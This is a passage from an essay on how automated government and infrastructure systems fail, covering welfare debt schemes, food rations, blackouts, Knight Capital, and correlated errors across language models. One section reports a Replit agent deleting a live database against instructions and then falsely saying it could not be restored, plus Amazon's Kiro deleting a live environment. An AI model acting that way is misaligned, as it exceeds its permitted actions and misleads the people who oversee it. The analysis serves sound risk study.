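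Judges have differed on whether Robodebt was a mistake. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. In 2026 a second judge called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and thought there was a strong case that officials had known it was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, particularly from 2017. The case settled, so no court has ruled on that claim. The documents are consistent with a scheme that began with a bad assumption and continued because people protected it.

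The 2026 settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of the refunds and the A$112 million agreed in 2020. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the savings the government had hoped for. The court expected fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 to be complete by February 2027 and individually assessed claims by July 2028, when some people would have waited more than a decade. A September report, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, gave an earlier date, the end of 2026.

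### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had cheated. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

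Government Technology reported that officials refused to explain what had gone wrong and would not confirm or deny a problem with data from a 30-year-old mainframe. In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claims of people who sued. They alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, then treated a report of no income in any week of that quarter as a lie. If so, it made the same mistake as Robodebt, but averaged income over a shorter period.

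According to the same claims, MiDAS sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to answer. People who did not answer were found to have committed fraud. Michigan's penalty was four times the disputed amount, so someone accused of taking US$5,000 could owe US$25,000 in total. The state then took money from wages and tax refunds. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a state audit found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

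The published error rates differ because they cover different cases. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, but people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was reviewing about 28,000 further cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). *IEEE Spectrum* later reported the totals from the agency's review. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

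Michigan stopped letting MiDAS operate without human checks in August 2015, more than a year after officials should have known about the problem. Two years later the state was refunding more than US$20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 it agreed to pay a further US$20 million to settle a lawsuit.

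A much better system could still make mostly false accusations, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950. About 85% of its 5,850 accusations are then false. If a newer model also catches 900 but wrongly flags only 1% of honest claims, or 990, more than half of the people it accuses are still innocent. A ministry that looked only at overall accuracy would approve this model, because it classifies about 99% of all claims correctly.

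### Full repayment for small mistakes in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud. The claims with the highest scores went to officials, who received no explanation of the score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

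An investigation could turn a small mistake into a large debt. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,800 of their payments, the tax authority could demand the entire €10,000 back, 50 times the €200 gap. The authority often stopped payments while it investigated, and it refused normal repayment plans to parents it considered fraudulent or grossly negligent. Many parents lost their savings, and some lost their homes.

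Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. It then ruled that the authority could consider whether repayment in full was proportionate. In 2017 the national ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of 232 families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority had advised the authority to compensate parents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

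Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered, but have since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000.

A more capable model would not have solved the main problem, because a model that was better at finding families with a missing €200 would have ruined more of them. A rough test for a badly specified goal is whether greater ability would improve the outcome, and by that test most of the financial harm came from the repayment rule. The model determined who faced that rule first, and its use of citizenship made the burden fall unfairly.

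### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local dealers, some of whom divert part of it and sell it at a higher price. Economists call this *leakage*. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began to require a member of each household to scan a fingerprint when collecting rations. The dealer's machine compared the print with Aadhaar, the national identity database. This was supposed to stop dealers from recording sales that never took place.

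The best evidence comes from Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. They worked with the state to introduce the machines earlier in some randomly chosen subdistricts than in others, in an area with about 15 million recipients. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, reported three results from this comparison:

- Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage.
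- The average household received about as much food as before, but collecting it took slightly more time and money.
- Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

The average therefore hid the harm, as it did in the Chinese countryside in 1959. An error rate can hide harm in the same way. Suppose fingerprint checks for a monthly ration fail 5% of the time. If the failures are random, about 46% of families will miss a ration at least once in a year, but few will miss several in a row. If the checks always fail for the same 5% of families, because their hands are worn from manual work, those families get nothing all year. Starvation is likely only in the second case, although the error rate is the same in both.

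In 2017 the state began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. Suppose a dealer received 1,000 kg in July and the machine recorded sales of 700 kg. The state would assume that he still had 300 kg and send only 700 kg for August. If he had already sold that 300 kg illegally, he would have only 700 kg for customers entitled to 1,000 kg. The state meant to punish the dealer, but he could pass the loss on to families who had nowhere else to buy cheap grain.

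Leakage fell sharply after this change, and so did the amount of food people received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. They see the result as a trade-off between corruption and exclusion.

In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study gave the false impression that an experiment had proved fingerprint checks reduced leakage. They are right on this point, because the randomised comparison found no reduction. The evidence for the later fall comes from comparing the same areas before and after the new allocation rule, when other things could also have changed. The evidence that the checks cut some households' rations is stronger, because it comes from the randomised comparison.

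A family could also lose its food because of a database entry, before any fingerprint check. The state cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist or were not entitled to food. The Wire reported that in a sample survey by the same economists, close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households.

In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. The state had cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she died asking for rice, while officials said she died of malaria. Campaigners have since attributed other deaths in the state to lost rations, but the government has generally blamed illness. Both explanations can be partly true, since hunger makes infections more deadly.

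No study has measured how many people died because of the reforms, and the reported cases are too few and too disputed to support an estimate. The randomised study does show the first step towards such deaths, which is that an identity check can deprive people of food they are entitled to. Whether they then starve depends on what else they can eat and how soon they get their ration back. Australia could refund A$751 million after several years, but restoring a ration late does not undo the hunger people suffered in the meantime.

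### Language models in official decisions

Language models make different errors. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Donald Trump had created to cut spending, used one to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer with no experience in health care or government wrote the tool, which labelled contracts "munchable" if Veterans Affairs could do without them.

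The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so it often missed the details of what the contractor did. It also invented values, listing about 1,100 contracts as worth US$34 million each, although some were worth only US$35,000. Its instructions were to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, but they included no information about what those staff could do.

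The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. The department said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The engineer said that nobody should simply follow the tool's output. The reporting shows that the government used a model without giving it the instructions or information the job required. It does not show that any patient was harmed, or which contracts officials would have cancelled without the tool.

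In late 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, followed police advice and barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The intelligence behind that advice mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the mistake came from a Google search, but in January 2026 he admitted that it came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The police evidence contained other errors, and an official review found that the force had looked for material to support a ban, so the committee might have made the same decision without the invented match.

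As well as Robodebt, Australia automated much of the process for suspending benefits when jobseekers fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments. According to Carney, parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before imposing some penalties, but nobody reprogrammed the software. The software also counted a 28-day deadline from the wrong date, which put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefits. In one three-month period the system suspended payments to about 30% of the people it covered.

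The government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review this system. Deloitte's 2025 report concluded it could not confirm that any aspect of the system complied with the law. A university researcher then found that the report cited academic works that did not exist and quoted words that the judge in an earlier Robodebt case had never written. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of its fee. The government said the main findings still stood. The false references did not cut anyone's benefits, but they were in a document meant to help ministers judge whether an automated system was safe to use.

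### How far the older cases apply to capable AI

Most of the older systems followed simple rules. The Royal Commission called Robodebt's automation "extremely rigid" because it could not depart from fixed actions (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). A capable model of late 2026 could read a woman's payslips, notice that she had worked for only half the year and ask for the missing ones. It could also read 431 tribunal decisions in an afternoon and report that the tribunal had repeatedly objected to the same method. Error rates such as Michigan's 85% are therefore weak evidence of how often such a model would be wrong.

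Incompetence only partly explains these failures. Lawyers had identified the faults in Robodebt and the Dutch scheme while both were still running, and people with power chose to continue. Robodebt also lacked a sound legal basis, so it does not fully meet the first condition for the risk, a lawful grant of authority. Its early stages resemble incompetent administration, but its last years were closer to indifference. Officials deleted their own lawyers' warning from the cabinet paper, and an AI system with perfect judgement would not have helped if they had deleted its warning too.

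The treatment of silence is more likely to carry over to more capable systems. All four systems made people prove that they were innocent, entitled or real, and those who could not lost money or food. A more capable system would not remove this problem if the government kept this requirement, because people would still move house, lose payslips and miss deadlines. It could make fewer errors per person checked but still harm just as many people if its low cost led the government to check ten times as many.

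Capable models could also make some errors harder to challenge. Robodebt applied one crude method to everybody, so Carney could explain the fault in a single ruling and hundreds of thousands of people could join one lawsuit. A language model could give each person a different, well-written reason for a debt. Most recipients would see only their own letter, and someone would have to compare thousands of letters to discover that they all relied on the same false assumption.

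## Automated control of power grids and markets

A faulty automatic action in a power grid can cut off a city before anyone knows that something is wrong, whereas someone who gets a false debt notice can appeal, even if the appeal takes years. Grid failures can also spread, while one false debt notice does not cause another. When a power line switches off, its electricity moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and switch off too. Stock markets are similar because every trade changes the price for the next one.

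| | Early sign of trouble | How long the main failure took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 2003 | Alarms stopped almost two hours earlier | 7 minutes | Tens of millions of people lost power |
| Texas, 2021 | Power stations ran short of gas before the power cuts began | More than two days | At least 246 deaths in the storm |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Error e-mails began 89 minutes before the market opened | 45 minutes | US$460 million lost |
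| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Voltage began to swing two hours earlier | Less than 90 seconds | More than 50 million people lost power |

None of these systems was AI in the modern sense, but they show how quickly an error can spread and how long its causes can go unnoticed beforehand.

### A silent alarm in Ohio

North American grid operators follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of its most important line or generator. After any loss, they have 30 minutes to prepare the grid to survive the next one, which they can do only if they know what they have lost.

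On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, did not know. Neither did MISO, the regional body that was supposed to watch over it. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's program for checking the grid fails because it has the wrong status for one line. An analyst fixes it by 13:07, forgets to turn its automatic runs back on, and goes to lunch. |
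| 13:31 | A generator on Lake Erie shuts down. FirstEnergy does not check whether the grid could survive another loss. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls without any warning. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that has briefly switched off. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it and dismisses the report. |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails. A backup takes over the stalled program and fails 13 minutes later. |
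| 15:05 | A line touches an overgrown tree and switches off, although it is carrying only 44% of its rated load. |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server. Its diagnostics show everything running, but the alarms are still frozen. |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and switches off. |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same. A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff about the missing alarms. |
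| 16:05:57 | A fourth line, called Sammis-Star, overloads and switches off, which starts the cascade. |

For most of this time, FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring utilities. The operators could have checked the data by hand, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The computer staff had received automatic messages about the server failures but did not tell the operators.

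The utilities also disagreed about how much power Sammis-Star could carry. FirstEnergy's emergency limit was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO and a neighbouring utility used 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have exceeded their limit but not FirstEnergy's.

The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit when it switched off. Its *relay*, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would have during a distant short circuit. The relay worked as designed, but it removed a line that the grid badly needed. Other relays did the same across the region, and by 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations.

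NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, not to a failed alarm or a tree. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, for example, and the company had no second alarm to signal that the first had stopped working.

The blackout led to about 90 excess deaths in New York City, a 28% rise in mortality, according to research cited in *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. People aged 65 to 74 were most at risk. Possible reasons include slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs after lifts stopped.

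### An incomplete list in Texas

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment across Texas. For more than two days the state had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service, equal to nearly half its record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC.

When a grid has too little power, the operator has to disconnect some customers or risk losing the whole grid. The Texas operator, ERCOT, began ordering cuts early on 15 February, and they peaked at 20,000 MW. The standard procedure spares sites on a list of critical customers. But most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the list or otherwise protected, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Some of the cuts therefore cut off gas to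 power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage.

Suppose a grid is short of 1,000 MW, and every 100 MW of cuts stops enough gas to shut down another 20 MW of generation. The first 1,000 MW of cuts costs the grid 200 MW, so the operator cuts another 200 MW, which costs 40 MW, and so on. If S is the original shortage and r is the generation lost for each megawatt cut, then:

total cuts = S + rS + r²S + … = S / (1 − r)

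The operator has to cut 1,250 MW if r = 0.2 and 2,000 MW if r = 0.5. If r is 1 or more, no amount of cutting eliminates the shortage. Because the error is in the list, an operator that follows the procedure perfectly can still make the shortage worse.

The real value of r is unknown. ERCOT had not expected its cuts to affect gas sites, and nobody could later measure the effect because so many of the sites had never been identified, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*. The main cause of the disaster was frozen equipment at power stations, not the list, and the second was frozen gas equipment, FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports. By 14 February, before the cuts began, 60% of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had already failed or reduced their output.

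More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, including 161 from cold and 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning (Insurance Journal, 2022). Another 22 people died because of dangerous roads, so not every death was due to the loss of power. The true total could be much higher. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the real number was four or five times as large (The Texas Tribune, 2022).

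People ordered these cuts, but an AI administrator with the same list could have made the same mistake faster. A capable one might have noticed that gas deliveries fell after each round of cuts, but it would then have had to work out how much of the fall came from the cuts and how much from the cold, which was also freezing gas wells.

### Knight Capital's missing limits

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how the router went wrong.

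In 2003 Knight stopped using an old trading feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The feature relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 the company installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

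Automatic e-mails about the fault began at 8:01 on 1 August. Staff had received 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Seven servers then worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order.

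Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. The company ended up with unwanted positions totalling US$6.65 billion and lost more than US$460 million.

The SEC found that several basic limits were missing:

- Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
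- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of US$2 million, but reaching the limit did not stop new orders. The final positions were more than 3,000 times as large.
- The main risk screen depended on a person watching it. It did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

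Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly US$7.5 million. The company fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could make similar errors.

The router's goal, filling customers' orders, was the right one, and Knight was entitled to use it. The harm was fairly easy to contain, since Knight bore most of the loss and could sell the shares, although other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. The same sort of error in a program that orders medicine or releases water from a dam would be much harder to undo.

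### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe that began with voltage rising too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which produced the main account. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page final report.

Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spain's solar and wind farms absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm generates 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. If it disconnects, it absorbs none, and the voltage rises further.

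Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. They could lower it with *shunt reactors*, which absorb reactive power, but staff in Spain had to switch the reactors by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

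The rest happened too fast for anyone to intervene:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large solar and wind farms reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, and the grid loses 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing another 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar farms in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
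| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails, and the grid collapses. |

Automatic protection drove this cascade. Each plant disconnected to save its own equipment, but that raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Spain allowed voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that level, which left no safety margin. Some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, or disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let the spike pass.

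The N-1 rule offers little protection when many parts share a weakness. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1% chance of disconnecting during a voltage spike. If they fail independently, the chance of losing ten or more at once is less than one in ten million. If they share a faulty setting that makes them all disconnect together, the chance of losing all 100 is 1%. The average number lost is one in both cases. Power stations that relied on copies of one AI model could share errors in the same way.

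Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its emergency systems also activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. These systems disconnect customers when there is too little generation. Disconnecting them does not remove the cause of excessive voltage, and it can raise the voltage further because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power.

Automation was only part of the problem. The panel blamed no single cause, and it recommended, among other things, switching the reactors automatically because manual switching was too slow. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish operator had already asked for rules that would make solar and wind farms help control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

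Officials reported eight deaths, but the wider toll is uncertain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. The weather was mild, and most people had power again by the next morning.

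### What automatic protection prevents

Despite these cases, large grids could hardly run without automatic control. A relay can disconnect a short circuit in less than a tenth of a second, before the fault damages equipment or disrupts the rest of the grid, and no person can react that fast.

Automatic protection also limited two of these blackouts. In 2003, quickly and automatically cutting off some customers helped keep the power on in most of New England. In 2025, the lines to France disconnected, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The power engineer Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, estimates that there are one or two major power failures a year worldwide, although equipment faults happen all the time. Nobody has a full count of the blackouts that relays prevent, because investigators study the failures. But since faults are so common and large blackouts so rare, protection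 almost certainly prevents far more failures than it causes.

This record gives only limited reassurance about AI administrators. A relay does one narrow job using a few local measurements, and engineers can test its settings in advance. Even so, the relays failed in 2003 under conditions that their settings did not suit. An AI system running a whole grid could take a much wider range of actions, and its operators could test only a small share of the situations it might face.

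### AI in control rooms and live systems

Much of the AI that grid operators had introduced by 2025 forecast demand or the output of solar and wind farms, while people or conventional software made the decisions. That year, California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages. Google's Green Light similarly suggests new timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Such systems are at the advice stage of delegation, but bad advice can still do harm. If operators trust a demand forecast that is too low, they may have too few power stations ready on a cold evening.

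AI has had direct control in some narrower settings. In 2018 Google described a system that ran the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a separate local system checked against safety limits. Staff could take back control at any time. A mistake might overheat some computers, but it would not cut off a city's heating.

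AI agents have also damaged live computer systems that people had allowed them to change. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. This was only partly a case of incompetence, because the agent had also ignored an instruction. An AI administrator that wrongly described damage to a power grid as permanent could discourage the grid's operators from trying a repair that would have worked.

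The Financial Times reported a similar case at Amazon in February 2026. Engineers had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. A service that shows customers their spending was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineers, not the AI, saying they had given the tool too much access. But the tool still made a bad choice, and its access determined how much damage that choice could do.

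## What would turn administrative error into mass death

The mistake by Amazon's coding tool was mostly an inconvenience. An equally bad decision about a country's grain could kill a great many people, but only if several conditions hold together:

- *Necessity*: the system controls something people cannot live without, such as food, water or winter heating.
- *No alternative*: people cannot get it anywhere else.
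- *Shared error*: the mistake affects many regions at once, so they cannot help one another.
- *Slow correction*: help takes longer to arrive than people can survive.

| | Necessity | No alternative | Shared error | Slow correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Partly | Partly | Yes | No, for most people |
| Food rations in Jharkhand | Yes | For some families | Partly | Disputed |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal | Yes | For many people | Yes | No, for most people |
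| Chinese famine of 1959–61 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Jharkhand most families kept their rations, so those who lost theirs still had neighbours with food. The blackout covered most of two countries but was short. A three-week blackout in January would have been far deadlier, because water pumps, pharmacies and heating need electricity.

Help arrives in time only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver < time the stocks last + time people can survive on too little

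In the imaginary country, the district with the bad forecast runs out of grain in late May. Suppose the ministry notices rising prices at the start of March, officials take two months to accept that the forecast was wrong, and imported grain takes three months to arrive. The grain then arrives at the start of August, more than two months too late. If officials had accepted the error at once, the grain would have arrived at the start of June, only days late. An AI administrator could notice and decide faster than officials, but the imports would still take three months.

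### Why shared errors are so dangerous

Suppose the system forecasts the harvest in n districts, and each forecast has an error with variance s², so that s is the typical size of an error. The correlation r measures how far the errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Adding up the errors gives n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², so the average error has variance:

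[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The table shows the result for 100 districts, with a typical error of 10,000 tonnes in each.

| Correlation (r) | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the national total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10s | 100,000 tonnes |
| 0.1 | 0.33s | 330,000 tonnes |
| 0.4 | 0.64s | 640,000 tonnes |
| 0.8 | 0.90s | 900,000 tonnes |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the national error. Adding districts shrinks only the 1/n part of the formula, so at r = 0.8 a million forecasts would still have an average error of about 0.89s.

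Shared errors also stop regions from helping one another. Suppose each of 100 regions needs 100 tonnes of grain and normally has 105, but has only 75 if its planner fails. Each planner has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the planners fail independently, one fails in an average year. Its region is 25 tonnes short, and the other 99 have 495 tonnes to spare. The country could feed everyone through 16 failures in the same year, and the chance of more than that is below one in a trillion.

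If all 100 regions share one planner, like the power plants that shared a faulty setting, and it has the same 1% chance of failing each year, the average number of regional failures per year is unchanged. But the regions now all fail together, in an average of one year in 100, and when they do, every region is 25 tonnes short and none has grain to spare. The chance of at least one such year in 30 is 26%.

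A shared planner has an advantage, because the government can test one system far more thoroughly than 100 separate ones. If better testing cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.1%, the chance of a failure over 30 years would fall to about 3%. Separate planners are also never fully independent, because they face the same droughts and often rely on the same official statistics.

### How often different models make the same mistake

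Recent measurements suggest that a government would avoid fewer shared errors than it might expect by using a different company's model in each region. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

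*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions, with models that answered incorrectly choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it could not be identified from the vote.

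Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Rearranging the variance formula gives the answer:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The models were fairly old. Some of their shared errors may also be reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently.

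Correlations between pairs of models also don't always show how likely all of them are to fail together. The table shows two countries, each with three planners and four equally common kinds of year.

| Kind of year | Planners that fail in the first country | Planners that fail in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

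Suppose two countries each have three planners. In both countries, each planner fails in half of all years and each pair fails together in a quarter of them, so any two planners' failures are uncorrelated. But all three fail together in a quarter of years in the first country and never in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these shared failures. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors on a mixed set of questions had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Buying from rival suppliers would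 therefore have made the errors only slightly more independent.

Forecasting is closer to a grain ministry's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That is close to the 0.8 in the harvest example, but it partly reflects how Spiro measured error. Three models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because all three would miss each outcome by the same amount.

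These studies gave every model the same questions, but each district has its own harvest. Errors in different districts would be highly correlated only if something biased them all in the same direction, such as a kind of drought absent from the models' training data or a national statistic that made conditions look better than they were. None of the studies measured the correlation between districts.

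Similar models can also leave people without alternatives. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Random selection would have left only about 0.3% of applicants without any interviews, but about 20% received none when each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But if relief agencies all used similar models, a family wrongly refused by one could be wrongly refused by the rest.

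### Why a faulty system may stay on

Suppose an AI system hands out monthly food rations to a million families and wrongly refuses 50,000 of them each month. The ministry has dismissed its clerks. If it switches the system off, 400,000 families will get nothing in each of the three months it takes to hire and train new staff. Even if the new clerks then make no mistakes, families will have missed 1.2 million rations, as many as the faulty system would withhold in two years. If the ministry had kept enough experienced clerks to limit the loss to 100,000 rations in one month, switching the system off would make up for that loss after two months.

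A minister may find the decision even harder because the public would blame the minister for the 400,000 rations lost in the first month, but might blame the software for the 50,000. Yet counting rations understates the case for switching off if the same 50,000 families go without every month.

A ministry can lose the ability to do its own work without deciding to. If a tenth of the officials who know how to allocate rations by hand leave each year, and nobody trains replacements, only about a third remain after ten years. The ministry would then depend on an AI system even though it works badly, unlike in accounts of gradual disempowerment, where people come to depend on AI because it works well.

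The evidence that governments will become this dependent on AI is mostly expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes one expert who expects society to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody will be able to "just turn it off". Another expert thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI came to support critical national infrastructure "without fallback mechanisms".

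### Harm by accumulation

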